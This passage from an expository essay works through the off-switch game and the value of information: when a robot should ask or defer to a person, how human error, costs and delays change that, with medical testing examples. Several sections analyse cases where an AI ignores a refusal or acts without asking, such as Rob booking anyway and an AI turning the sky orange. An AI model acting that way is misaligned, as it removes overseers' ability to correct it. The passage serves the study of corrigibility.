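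Neth works through a second hotel problem, in which Rob is much more confident that Alice would like the hotel. Its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking has an expected utility of 40. She would refuse with probability 0.1, and her refusal would prevent an average loss of 5. Asking her is therefore worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which raises the expected utility from 40 to 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

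When the values ran from −40 to 60, asking was worth 8, or sixteen times as much. The part of the range below zero was four times as long, so a loss was four times as likely and four times as large on average. In general, if the values are spread evenly over a range of length w, and the part below zero has length d, less than half of w, then p is d/w, L is d/2, and asking is worth d²/(2w). If the range ran from −1 to 99, asking would be worth 0.005.

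Theorem 1 still applies to a range from −1 to 99, so deferring is strictly better than booking. But the advantage is only 0.005, on a booking with an expected utility of 49, and it would disappear if asking lowered utility by that much. The theorem guarantees a positive advantage but sets no minimum size.

### The bell curve

Beliefs about a person's preferences seldom have sharp ends, and a common assumption is that U follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Let its mean be μ, and let its standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread, be σ. An agent that learns whether U is positive before it chooses can expect the average of max(U, 0). Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, give this average as

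E[max(U, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ).

Here φ(x) is the height at x of the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Φ(x) is the probability that a value drawn from that curve falls below x. The value of asking is this average minus the expected utility of the best guess, which is μ if μ is positive and 0 otherwise. If μ is positive, μΦ(μ/σ) − μ equals −μΦ(−μ/σ), because Φ(x) and Φ(−x) add up to 1. If μ is negative, there is nothing to subtract, and μΦ(μ/σ) is the same as −|μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ). In both cases

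value of information = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula that explains the two terms. Φ(−|μ|/σ) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If she overruled it at random, the robot would lose |μ| on average each time, so the expected loss would be |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ). The term σφ(μ/σ) is what the robot gains because she overrules it only when it is wrong.

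With σ = 1, the formula gives these values.

| Mean μ | Probability p that the best guess is wrong | Average loss L when it is wrong | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.37 | 0.0085 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.28 | 0.0004 |

When the mean rises from 1 to 3, the value of asking falls by a factor of more than 200. Most of the fall comes from p, since the average loss drops by less than half. A negative mean gives the same value as a positive one of the same size. When the mean is negative, the robot's best guess is to switch itself off, and asking protects it against missing a good action.

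The ratio of the mean to the standard deviation matters more than either number alone. If μ and σ are both 3, asking is worth 0.25, which is over 600 times its value when μ is 3 and σ is 1. For any fixed μ, the value of asking shrinks towards zero as σ does.

### Rare but enormous losses

A normal distribution gives almost no probability to values far from its mean, so when the best guess is very likely to be right, the rare errors are also small. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, point out that a normal distribution is often not a natural assumption, and solve the game for any distribution. If the person always answers correctly, the solution depends on only three numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average utility when it is good, and its average utility when it is bad.

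Suppose a robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, so asking is worth 0.0004. If there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that the action would be a disaster with a utility of −1000, the expected utility of acting falls from 3 to about 2. Acting is still the best choice without asking, and the hypotheses under which acting is best still have more than 99.7% of the probability. But asking is now worth about 1, more than 2,500 times as much.

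Hypotheses that nearly agree on probabilities can therefore still differ in expected loss. The next table varies only the size of the loss in the earlier example, where a booking is worth 10 with probability 0.99 and −500 with probability 0.01.

| Loss if the action is bad | Expected utility of acting | Best guess | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.89 | Act | 0.01 |
| 10 | 9.8 | Act | 0.1 |
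| 500 | 4.9 | Act | 5 |
| 990 | 0 | Tie | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | −9,990.1 | Don't act | 9.9 |

Up to a loss of 990, the value of asking rises in proportion to the loss. Above 990, the robot's best guess is not to act, even though hypotheses with 99% of the probability recommend acting. Asking is then worth only the benefit the robot would otherwise miss, which is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 however large the loss becomes. The formula p × L still holds, but the best guess is now wrong with probability 0.99 and its average loss is 10. A robot that ignored the 1% would act and expose the person to an expected loss of 10,000.

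Asking is also worth little when the hypotheses often disagree about which option is best but the options differ only slightly in value. If Alice is equally likely to prefer either of two hotels, by a margin of 0.1, Rob's best guess is wrong half the time but loses only 0.1 when it is, so asking is worth 0.05.

Lee and colleagues calculated the value of perfect information for a medical trial that compared three inhaler therapies in 449 patients with chronic lung disease. They valued a year of life in full health at $50,000, in 2006 Canadian dollars. The single-inhaler therapy was best on average and in 80% of the resamples, which are random redraws of the trial data that show how far chance might have shifted the result. The best guess therefore had about a 20% chance of being wrong. Perfect information was worth about $1,000 per patient, which implies an average loss of about $5,000 per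 patient when the best guess is wrong. If a year of full health is valued at $100,000, perfect information is worth about $1,550 per patient.

Jackson and colleagues recommend multiplying the value per person by the number of people the decision will affect. If 100,000 patients will get whichever inhaler therapy the doctors choose, an answer worth $1,000 per patient is worth $100 million. The number of patients doesn't change each patient's probability of getting the wrong treatment, but one answer can correct the treatment of all of them.

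### Disagreeing about how good, but not about what to do

When acting is the best guess, p × L does not depend on the size of the benefit in the good cases. Hypotheses can therefore differ greatly about how good an action is without making a question about it valuable. For example, Rob had no reason to ask Alice anything when the values ranged from 0 to 100.

Suppose the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 990, instead of −10 to 90. The range is ten times as long, so Rob is much less certain how much she would like it. But the probability that she would refuse falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the average loss in those cases is still 5, so asking is worth 0.05 instead of 0.5. The extra uncertainty makes the question less valuable because it is all about how much Alice would gain.

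Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the more uncertain a robot is, the stronger its incentive to preserve its off switch. This is true of a bell curve with a fixed mean, because widening the curve puts more probability on the wrong side of zero and makes the errors there larger. For other kinds of uncertainty, it depends on where the uncertainty lies. In the longer hotel range, the mean has also risen, from 40 to 490, so there is less reason to ask because the booking looks so good.

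A designer might try to keep a robot willing to ask by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated how this would affect a robot that gets a noisy signal of each customer's preferences. Extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer, but its average utility for the customers was highest when its uncertainty was exactly what the signal justified. A robot that is too uncertain may propose the wrong action, and a person who can only approve or reject the proposal cannot replace it with a better one. The loss from extra uncertainty was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

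### Asking people whether they want a lobotomy

An exchange on an online forum applies this reasoning to an AI that learns human preferences by asking questions. One participant considers whether such an AI would ask people if they wanted a lobotomy and a lifetime of drug-induced pleasure. If the AI thinks a yes is very unlikely, the question has very little value, so the AI has little reason to ask and leaves people alone. If it is seriously unsure, the question is valuable, and it seems reasonable for the AI to ask before doing anything. If it is almost certain that people do want the lobotomy, it again has little reason to ask, but its best guess is to go ahead.

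To put numbers on the example, suppose a lobotomy has a utility of 10 if people want it and −1000 if they don't.

| Probability that people want it | Best guess | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Leave people alone | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | Leave people alone | 5 |
| 0.999 | Go ahead | 1 |
| 0.999999 | Go ahead | 0.001 |

With these utilities, an AI that is 99.9% sure of a yes has a hundred times as much reason to ask as one that is 99.9% sure of a no, because an unwanted operation is a hundred times worse than failing to do a wanted one. But greater confidence in a yes can outweigh this difference. An AI that thinks a no has only a one-in-a-million chance has less reason to ask than the one that is 99.9% sure of a no, and it would operate without asking if asking had any noticeable downside.

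All these values depend on the AI's own probabilities, not on what people really want. The participant therefore thinks the main difficulty lies in the AI's beliefs, and in how to keep it from becoming confident of something badly wrong about human preferences.

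## Answers that may be wrong

Theorem 1 of the off-switch game assumes that the person never makes a mistake. Her refusal would always be right, so deferring to her has some value, however small, unless one action is best under every hypothesis. If she sometimes errs, a refusal is weaker evidence. An agent that was confident enough beforehand may then do best to go ahead despite a refusal, in which case asking is worth exactly zero.

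### How much error a question can bear

Suppose acting is the best guess. The action is bad with probability p, in which case it loses L on average, and good with probability 1 − p, in which case it gains G on average. The person's answer is wrong with probability ε, the error rate, which is below one half and the same for good and bad actions.

If the agent obeys a "no", it avoids the loss whenever the action is bad and she says so, which is worth (1 − ε)pL. It also gives up the gain whenever the action is good and she refuses by mistake, which costs ε(1 − p)G. Obeying is therefore better than ignoring her only if

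(1 − ε)pL > ε(1 − p)G,

which is the same as

ε < pL / (pL + (1 − p)G).

Once ε reaches this limit, acting is still optimal whether the answer is "yes" or "no", so the question is worthless.

In the notation of the off-switch game, pL is the expected damage D and (1 − p)G is the expected benefit B, so the limit on the error rate ε is D/(B + D). Below that limit, the question is worth D − ε(B + D). In the original hotel problem, where B is 18 and D is 8, the limit is about 31%. If Alice errs one time in ten, she is still worth asking, but the value of the question falls from 8 to 5.4.

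The next table returns to the action that is worth 10 with probability 0.99 and causes a loss with probability 0.01.

| Loss if the action is bad | Best guess | Value of asking if answers are always right | Error rate that makes asking worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Act | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 10 | Act | 0.1 | 1% |
| 500 | Act | 5 | 34% |
| 990 | Tie | 9.9 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | Don't act | 9.9 | 0.1% |

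When the loss is 500, the agent should listen even to a rather unreliable person, although it is 99% sure that the action is good. When acting and not acting look equally good, any answer better than a coin toss is worth something. When the loss is a million, the agent's best guess is not to act, and only a "yes" could change its mind. The person can then persuade it only if their error rate is below B/(B + D), about one in a thousand, because a mistaken "yes" would be so damaging.

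People may be more prone to one kind of mistake than the other. Wängberg and colleagues therefore allow separate error rates. If the person refuses a good action with probability ε₊ and approves a bad one with probability ε₋, acting beats deferring when

ε₊B > (1 − ε₋)D.

If she never refuses a good action, the left side is zero, so deferring is never worse than acting, however many bad actions she approves. If she approves half of all bad actions, for example, she still prevents half of the expected damage. But if she refuses even a few good actions, deferring can be worse than acting when the agent is already nearly sure its action is good, even if she catches every bad one.

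### Rob books anyway

Neth uses misleading answers to argue that an AI might not defer even if it values information. The example is the hotel whose value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. B is 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 and D is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the limit is 0.5/41, or about 1.2%.

Suppose Alice's error rate is 2%. Rob then hears "no" with probability 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.116. After a "no", there is an 84% chance that she wouldn't like the hotel. But on average she would lose only 5 in those cases and gain 45 in the others, so booking still has an expected utility of about 2.8. Rob therefore books the hotel even though her "no" is probably correct. Since he would also book after a "yes", her answer is worth nothing to him.

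Neth gives several reasons why an AI might expect misleading answers. A noisy channel might turn a "yes" into a "no", though better engineering could perhaps fix that. It is harder to prevent people from lying, deceiving themselves about what they want, or misleading the AI for strategic reasons. A designer could try to make the AI treat every answer as reliable, but Neth argues that an AI needs an accurate model of people for many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. An AI that ruled out misleading signals would do so badly at these tasks that people would be unlikely to use it for anything critical.

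Alice's answer can be worthless at any positive error rate, however small, because Rob may be even more confident. If the hotel's value ranges from −1 to 99, an error rate of about 0.01% is enough to make her answer worthless.

Neth grants that it looks acceptable for Rob not to defer to someone who may be mistaken, if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to help designers who can't specify human preferences correctly. If Rob always deferred, they wouldn't need to get his beliefs about those preferences right either. When answers can mislead him, though, whether he defers depends on his prior, and a good prior is presumably as hard to specify as the preferences themselves.

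Neth's more serious case comes from Russell. An AI considers a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If it is quite confident that people would accept this, and thinks they might answer wrongly, it may go ahead without asking. The table above suggests that the fault would lie in the AI's estimate of the risk. An AI that gave even a 1% probability to a very large loss would listen to quite unreliable people, so an AI that doesn't listen must think such a loss extremely unlikely.

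### Hearing an answer and being bound by it

Asking Alice and deferring to her have given the same result so far, but the results differ when her answers are misleading, as the expected utilities for the −10 to 90 hotel show.

| Alice's error rate | Book without asking | Hear her answer, then choose | Defer to her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 0.5% | 40 | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| 2% | 40 | 40 | 39.7 |
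| 10% | 40 | 40 | 36.4 |

Hearing Alice's answer is never worse than booking the hotel at once, as Good's theorem requires. The theorem doesn't apply to deferring to her, because Rob then can't book the hotel if she refuses.

As the error rate rises, the value of hearing an answer therefore falls to zero but no lower, while the value of deferring becomes negative. Neth takes little comfort from the first result, because a Rob who listens to Alice and then does what he already planned to do is no easier to control than one who never asks.

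### The first small amount of information

An answer that is wrong half the time is no better than a coin toss, so it is worth nothing. In the original hotel problem, making Alice more reliable does not help Rob until her error rate drops to 31%. Each further percentage-point reduction is worth 0.26 to him.

In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that something similar happens in a wide range of decisions. Under their conditions, the value of information per unit shrinks to zero as the amount does. Unless the information is useless in any amount, its value must rise faster over some range of larger amounts. If every unit has the same price, nobody will buy only a small amount.

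For an agent with a few distinct options, this follows from the regions of belief described earlier, since a slight shift usually leaves the agent's belief in the same region. But the theorem also covers agents who can adjust their actions smoothly.

Suppose an agent must guess a number that is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. It may guess any value between 0 and 1, and it loses the square of its error. Without information it guesses 0.5 and loses 0.25. Then it hears a clue that is right with probability (1 + θ)/2, so that θ = 0 gives no information and θ = 1 gives the truth. The agent moves its guess up or down by θ/2, and its expected loss falls by θ²/4. A clue with θ = 0.1 is therefore worth 0.0025, a hundredth of the 0.25 that the truth is worth.

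Radner and Stiglitz assumed finitely many hypotheses and answers. As Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, set out the theorem, it has two further conditions:

- As information increases from zero, the probability of each answer under each hypothesis changes smoothly.
- The agent has an optimal plan that changes continuously as information shrinks to zero, and that ends with the same action for every answer.

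Under these conditions, a little information changes the agent's action only a little, and a small change from the best guess barely affects expected utility. If the action doesn't change at all, the information has no effect. In both cases, the agent's gain is less than proportional to the amount of information.

The second condition fails if two actions are tied, because the slightest clue can then make the agent switch from one to the other. It can also fail if a small amount of information means a small chance of a conclusive answer. In the guessing problem, suppose that when the true number is 1, the agent learns this for certain with probability θ, and otherwise hears nothing. With θ = 0.1 this is worth about 0.013, or five times as much as the clue. Halving θ roughly halves this value but cuts the clue's value to a quarter.

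Chade and Schlee extend the theorem to infinitely many hypotheses and answers, which most applications involve. The extension requires stronger smoothness conditions, and they give examples in which the result fails without them. They also consider whether measuring information in different units could remove the effect. It can't, because if the first unit has zero marginal value and a positive marginal cost, the agent prefers buying none to buying a little, even if a larger amount would be worth buying.

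The effect disappears in some well-known models that measure information by the number of independent observations, each with normally distributed error. In these models, even a few observations separate the hypotheses. Chade and Schlee still think increasing returns are hard to rule out in general, and they give an example in which the value rises at an increasing rate with the number of observations. The same pattern can occur when nearly all of the robot's belief favors the same action. Suppose its belief about U is a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and each test of the action measures U with an error that also has a standard deviation of 1. If the robot must choose between acting and switching off, one test is worth about 0.0005 and a second adds about 0.0014.

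*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (de Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition that does not depend on the agent's preferences. It defines a quantity that measures, roughly, how fast the answers begin to carry information as the amount increases from zero. If this quantity is zero, the first small amount has zero marginal value for every agent. If it is positive, then under general assumptions the marginal value is positive for some decision.

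Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, reaches a different result by letting the agent have the most useful information of a given amount. The amount is the average distance between the prior and the posteriors, such as the average fall in entropy. The first small amount then always has a positive marginal value if at least two actions are worth considering, and that value never rises as the amount grows. This is because the agent can always use a tenth of the information needed for a full answer to get a one-in-ten chance of that answer.

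For example, suppose Alice replies to only one message in five, at random, but always truthfully. For the −10 to 90 hotel, asking would be worth 0.5 if she always replied, so here it is worth 0.1. On average, it gives Rob about 0.09 bits of information. If Alice instead always replied but erred 2% of the time, asking would give him about 0.38 bits but would be worth nothing.

Whitmeyer also considers, for each amount of information, the least useful kind. With finitely many hypotheses and actions, a small amount of this kind is worth exactly zero at almost every prior. Rob's question about the threshold of 40 shows how much information can be worth nothing.

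### People who err when little is at stake

A fixed error rate makes Alice as likely to approve a disaster as a slightly disappointing hotel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which the person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She lets the robot act with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where β measures how unreliable she is. If β is 1, she wrongly refuses an action worth 1 about 27% of the time, but an action worth 5 less than 1% of the time. As β approaches 0 she becomes the perfect judge of Theorem 1. As β grows without limit, her answers become coin tosses.

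By Corollary 1, deferring is optimal for a robot that is certain of U only if the person chooses rationally. The robot has nothing to learn from her, so any chance that she will choose wrongly makes deferring strictly worse than acting on its own judgment. For example, if it knows that U is 3 and she would refuse with probability 0.05, deferring loses 0.15 on average.

Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car knows that it should drive there safely. The toddler is unlikely to understand any fault in its driving, so it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch.

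Theorem 2 covers a robot that is uncertain, with beliefs about U that follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let Δ be the expected utility of deferring minus that of the robot's best guess. Then

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

Here C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. She does this by pressing the off switch if μ is positive, and by letting the action go ahead if μ is negative. As with the perfect judge, |μ|Pr(C) is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random, and the other term is the gain from her judgement.

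The slope π′ is the rate at which her probability of approving rises with U, and E[π′] is its average over the robot's beliefs. If her answers don't depend on U, the slope is zero and there is no gain. The variance σ² multiplies the slope because her judgement is more useful when the robot is more uncertain about U.

The formula follows from a property of the bell curve. For any smooth function f, E[U f(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)]. A robot that defers gets U with probability π(U) and otherwise 0, so it can expect

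E[Uπ(U)] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′].

If μ is positive, the best guess is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability that she presses the switch. If μ is negative, the best guess is to switch off, which is worth 0, and E[π] is the probability that she overrules that guess.

For the person in this model, E[π′] is the average of π(1 − π) divided by β. The product π(1 − π) is largest when she is equally likely to approve or refuse and close to zero when her answer is almost certain, so a predictable answer is of little use to the robot. If she is unreliable, β is large, and dividing by it reduces the gain further.

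The next table gives the terms for σ = 1 and β = 1, with the value of asking a perfect judge for comparison.

| Mean μ | σ²E[π′] | \|μ\|Pr(C) | Δ | Δ with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.207 | 0 | 0.207 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.178 | 0.303 | −0.125 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.311 | −0.195 | 0.0085 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.208 | −0.148 | 0.0004 |

Only the robot with no leaning either way should defer to this person. The others do better by acting, and if they could hear her answer and ignore it, they would act whatever she said. The loss from deferring is smaller at a mean of 3 than at 2 because more is usually at stake, so she makes fewer mistakes.

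More uncertainty can reverse the result. If μ is 1 and σ is 2 instead of 1, Δ rises from −0.125 to about 0.21. A small chance of disaster can also reverse it, as long as the person would recognize the disaster. If the robot with a mean of 3 also assigns a one-in-a-thousand chance to a utility of −1000, deferring is better than acting by about 0.85, because she would almost certainly stop the action in that case.

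### Learning from stated preferences

In the off-switch game, the robot learns what the person wants only from her decision about the switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds an earlier step, in which she sends the robot a message listing some of her preferences. In the paper's example, she compares risotto recipes that differ only in the amount of butter. The robot fits a statistical model to these comparisons to estimate how much she would like any recipe and how uncertain each estimate is. It can then make a new recipe, keep to her usual one, or propose the new one and let her decide. Her choices are noisy, and she is most likely to err when two recipes are almost equally good.

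The best choice depends on whether the robot is uncertain and whether she makes mistakes.

| | She never errs | She sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is certain of her preferences | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is never optimal |
| The robot is uncertain | Deferring is always optimal | It depends on the amount of uncertainty and error |

These results agree with those of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, but here the robot's uncertainty comes from learning rather than from an assumed bell curve. Wängberg and colleagues represent a person's mistakes as the choices of someone trying to minimize her own utility. Benavoli and colleagues find this assumption counterintuitive and also drop it.

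If each message a person has to send makes her worse off, a robot that is certain of her preferences should never defer to her, even if she never errs. Benavoli and colleagues interpret this as the robot disabling its off switch, because they assume that a robot that doesn't defer will carry out its proposal. They conclude that a person who wants to keep the off switch shouldn't penalize the robot for communicating with her.

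They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons, and compared four ways of drawing conclusions from the data. Three kept track of the remaining uncertainty, and robots using them sometimes deferred, with only small differences between the methods. The fourth kept only the most probable estimate of her preferences, which they treat as equivalent to using an ordinary neural network, and the robot using it never deferred.

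That result follows from the theory, since a robot with a single estimate behaves as if it were certain, and the simulated person made mistakes. It is not evidence about how any existing AI system behaves, but it does show that a robot can have reasons for doubt and fail to act on them. After 30 noisy comparisons, all four robots had the same reasons for doubt, but one had discarded the information it needed to see that asking was worthwhile.

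Benavoli and colleagues assume that the person and the robot share the same prior about her preferences, which they admit is unlikely in practice. They suggest looking for priors that favour deferring when the stakes are high. Such a prior would make the robot more willing to accept correction, but designers would still have to choose it well, which is the difficulty Neth raised.

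## The price of asking

A question can be worth something and still not be worth asking, because the person may charge for the answer or lose time giving it, or the opportunity may get worse while the agent waits.

### Waiting for a reply

Suppose acting is the best guess. The action is bad with probability p and then loses L; otherwise it gains G. The person always answers correctly. Asking reduces the payoff by c, and waiting for the reply reduces the gain from G to δG. If δ is 0.98, waiting reduces the gain by 2%.

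An agent that acts at once can expect (1 − p)G − pL. An agent that asks avoids the loss, but it pays c in every case and gets only δG when the action is good, so it can expect (1 − p)δG − c. Asking is better when

pL > c + (1 − p)(1 − δ)G.

The left side is the value of information, p × L. The right side is the price, which is the cost of asking plus the part of the gain that the agent expects to lose by waiting.

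Let p be 0.001, G be 100, δ be 0.98 and c be 0. Waiting for an answer then reduces the expected gain by 0.999 × 0.02 × 100, or about 2. If a bad action loses 1,000, the answer is worth 1, so the agent should act without asking. If it loses 10,000, the answer is worth 10, so the agent should ask. The two choices are equally good when the loss L is 1,998.

A faster reply can reverse the first result. If waiting lost 1% of the gain instead of 2%, the loss would be 0.999, and an answer worth 1 would just make up for it. With G at 1,000, however, waiting loses about 20, and even the agent that stands to lose 10,000 should act without asking. The size of the gain made no difference to an agent whose best guess was to act when replies were instant, but it matters when they are delayed, because postponing a larger gain loses more.

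An agent gives up nothing by waiting for an answer if it wouldn't act without one. If a bad action loses a million, the expected loss is 1,000, so the agent won't act without permission. The question is then worth 0.999 × 98, or about 98, and the agent should ask if c is lower than that.

Waiting for a slow reply is harder to justify when the reply may be wrong. If L is 10,000 and the person is wrong with probability ε about good and bad actions alike, asking and then obeying her beats acting at once only if ε is below about 7.4%. An agent that had already waited and heard a refusal would obey it at any error rate up to about 9.3%. Between these two rates, the agent would obey a refusal, but waiting for her answer isn't worthwhile.

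The rule also assumes that the agent must either act or wait. An agent that can undo its action might book the hotel, ask Alice straight away, and cancel if she objects. It then keeps the whole gain if the action is good and loses only the cost of cancelling if it is bad.

### Testing a patient

Medicine has had a version of this rule since the 1970s. A doctor who suspects a disease can leave the patient untreated, treat at once, or order a test and treat only if the result is positive. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two probabilities of disease between which the test is worth doing. Below the lower one, the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the higher one, the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing.

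The formulas, as Böttcher and Felder (2025) set them out in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, need five quantities. Treating a patient who has the disease gains b, and treating one who doesn't loses l. The test detects the disease with probability s when it is present and gives a false alarm with probability f when it is absent. The test's burden t combines its cost with any harm it does. Then

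testing threshold = (f l + t) / (f l + s b),

test-treatment threshold = ((1 − f) l − t) / ((1 − f) l + (1 − s) b).

Suppose treatment benefits a sick patient by 100 units and harms a healthy one by 10, and the test is right nine times in ten in both groups. Without a test, the doctor should treat anyone whose probability of disease is above 10/110, or 9.1%. The next table shows how the test's burden changes the thresholds.

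| Burden of the test | Neither test nor treat below | Treat without testing above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 47.4% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 42.1% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 21.1% |
| 7.27 | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Even a test with no burden is worthless to a patient whose probability of disease is below 1.1%, because a positive result wouldn't justify treatment. A burden of 1 raises the threshold for testing to 2.2%. For a patient at 2%, a positive result would justify treatment, but the test is worth only 0.82, which is less than its burden, so the doctor should skip it. Once the burden reaches 7.27, the lower and upper thresholds for testing meet, and no patient should have the test.

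Emergency doctors apply such a threshold to pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can kill. They first check with a D-dimer blood test, and a positive result obliges them to order a CT scan. Freund, Rousseau and colleagues (2015), in *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, cite a calculation by Pauker and Kassirer's method that puts the testing threshold at 1.8%. Below that probability of embolism, the scans that follow positive results would do more harm than good. They also cite an estimate for 10,000 patients who have none of eight warning signs. Testing them all might find 30 clots that doctors would otherwise miss, but it might also cause 73 serious complications, 36 of them fatal. The estimate is rough, with a range of 4 to 69 deaths.

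A blood test can do harm on average. This doesn't contradict the theorem that free information cannot hurt, because the theorem assumes the doctor can choose how to act on the result, and a doctor who must order a scan after every positive result is deferring to the test.

Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, calculated when a €0.71 rapid malaria test is worth using on patients with a fever in Burkina Faso. In the rainy season, malaria causes about 25% of fevers in patients aged five and over. If only deaths from the disease and the drugs count, testing is best when the probability of malaria is between 3% and 60.9%, so a nurse should test these patients. When the researchers also counted money, valuing each death averted at €3,150, the test was worth using only if it cost less than €0.64, so the nurse should not use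 it. The standard drugs would not be worth their cost either, but an older and much cheaper combination would be, and the nurse could give it without a test.

Children under five with a fever in the rainy season have malaria about 63% of the time, and the disease is far more dangerous to them. They should get treatment at once, whether or not the calculation includes money. Testing them isn't worth even its small price because the result would hardly ever justify withholding the drug.

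### One answer for many decisions

The ask-or-skip rule can mislead an agent that applies it to one decision at a time. Suppose an assistant has to file 10,000 documents. Its guess about where each one belongs is wrong with probability 0.005, and a mistake loses 10, so the expected loss from guessing, pL, is 0.05. Asking a question loses 0.1, so the assistant should file any single document without asking.

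If the mistakes are independent, never asking is also the right policy for the whole pile, because asking about every document would cost 1,000 and save 500. If instead a single convention governs all the documents, the guesses are all right or all wrong together. The expected loss from never asking is still 500, but one answer can remove all of it, so a question that costs 0.1 is worth up to 500. It is worth less if the answer may be mistaken, doesn't cover every document, or comes late. After 9,000 documents, it would be worth only 50, unless the assistant can go back and refile the earlier ones.

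An assistant that considers each document separately never asks, because each time it compares an expected loss of 0.05 from guessing with a loss of 0.1 from asking. At the end, there is a 1 in 200 chance that it has misfiled all 10,000 documents and lost 100,000. It should have compared the two losses for the whole pile, because it is choosing one convention for all the documents, and for that choice L is 100,000.

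In this example, a question is worth asking if the answer settles more than two documents, so one answer doesn't need to settle everything. If the pile comes from 100 clients, each with a different convention, the assistant should ask 100 questions, which would cost 10 and save 500.

Health economists routinely multiply an answer's value per patient by the number of patients it affects, as in the inhaler example. Dutch guidelines for economic evaluation require an estimate of the value of perfect information unless a treatment is certain to be cost-effective, according to *Home Telemonitoring and a Diagnostic Algorithm in the Management of Heart Failure*. That study counts 53,000 to 61,000 eligible people in each of the five years that the decision is expected to stand. It also discounts later years by 4% a year, because an answer is worth less if its benefits come later.

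The total value of information can be very large. *Value of information analysis in telehealth for chronic heart failure management* considers about 2.8 million Dutch patients over 20 years. If a year of healthy life is worth €20,000, perfect information about whether to adopt the technology is worth more than €4.5 billion, or roughly €1,600 per patient. At €5,000 per year of healthy life, it is worth slightly more than €10 million, or less than €4 per patient. The current evidence then favours rejecting the technology, and further research wouldn't repay its cost, even with so many patients.

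### When to stop asking

The value of one question can also depend on another when there is only one decision to make, as with the two covered coins. An agent that can ask several questions one at a time therefore needs to value the whole sequence, including the option to stop early.

Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, analyzed this kind of choice. At each stage, the agent can stop and take an action, or pay for another observation. Let V(P) be the expected utility of the best action when the agent's belief is P, and let Pₑ be its belief after answer e. If W(P) is the value of choosing well from that point on, then

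W(P) = max { V(P), −c + Σₑ P(e) W(Pₑ) }.

The agent should stop when the first term is larger. If the number of questions is limited, it can solve the equation backwards, starting from W = V after the last question and calculating the value of each earlier stage. An agent that judges each question on its own mistakenly puts V in place of W on the right-hand side, which treats every question as if it were the last.

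In *How Much Evidence Should One Collect?*, Heesen (2013) studies a scientist who must decide whether a proposition is true. Each piece of evidence points the wrong way with probability ε. Suppose she initially gives the proposition a probability of 0.1, ε is also 0.1, a wrong conclusion loses 100 and each piece of evidence costs 1. If she decides at once, she should reject the proposition, with an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10.

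A single piece of evidence is worth nothing to her. If it is unfavourable, she rejects the proposition with more confidence. If it is favourable, her probability rises to exactly 0.5, where accepting and rejecting are equally good. Rejecting is optimal either way, and a question is worthless exactly when one choice is optimal whatever the answer.

Yet under Heesen's solution, she should collect evidence until the favourable pieces outnumber the unfavourable ones by three, in which case she accepts the proposition, or the unfavourable ones are ahead by one, in which case she rejects it. The first piece is unfavourable 82% of the time, so she usually stops there, and on average she needs only about 1.4 pieces. Her expected loss, including the cost of the evidence, falls from 10 to about 2.7.

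The first piece of evidence is useful because it shows her whether more would be worth having. If it is favourable, her expected loss is 50 if she decides immediately and 3.7 if she continues. In effect, she pays 1 for an 18% chance of learning that her first guess deserves a serious check.

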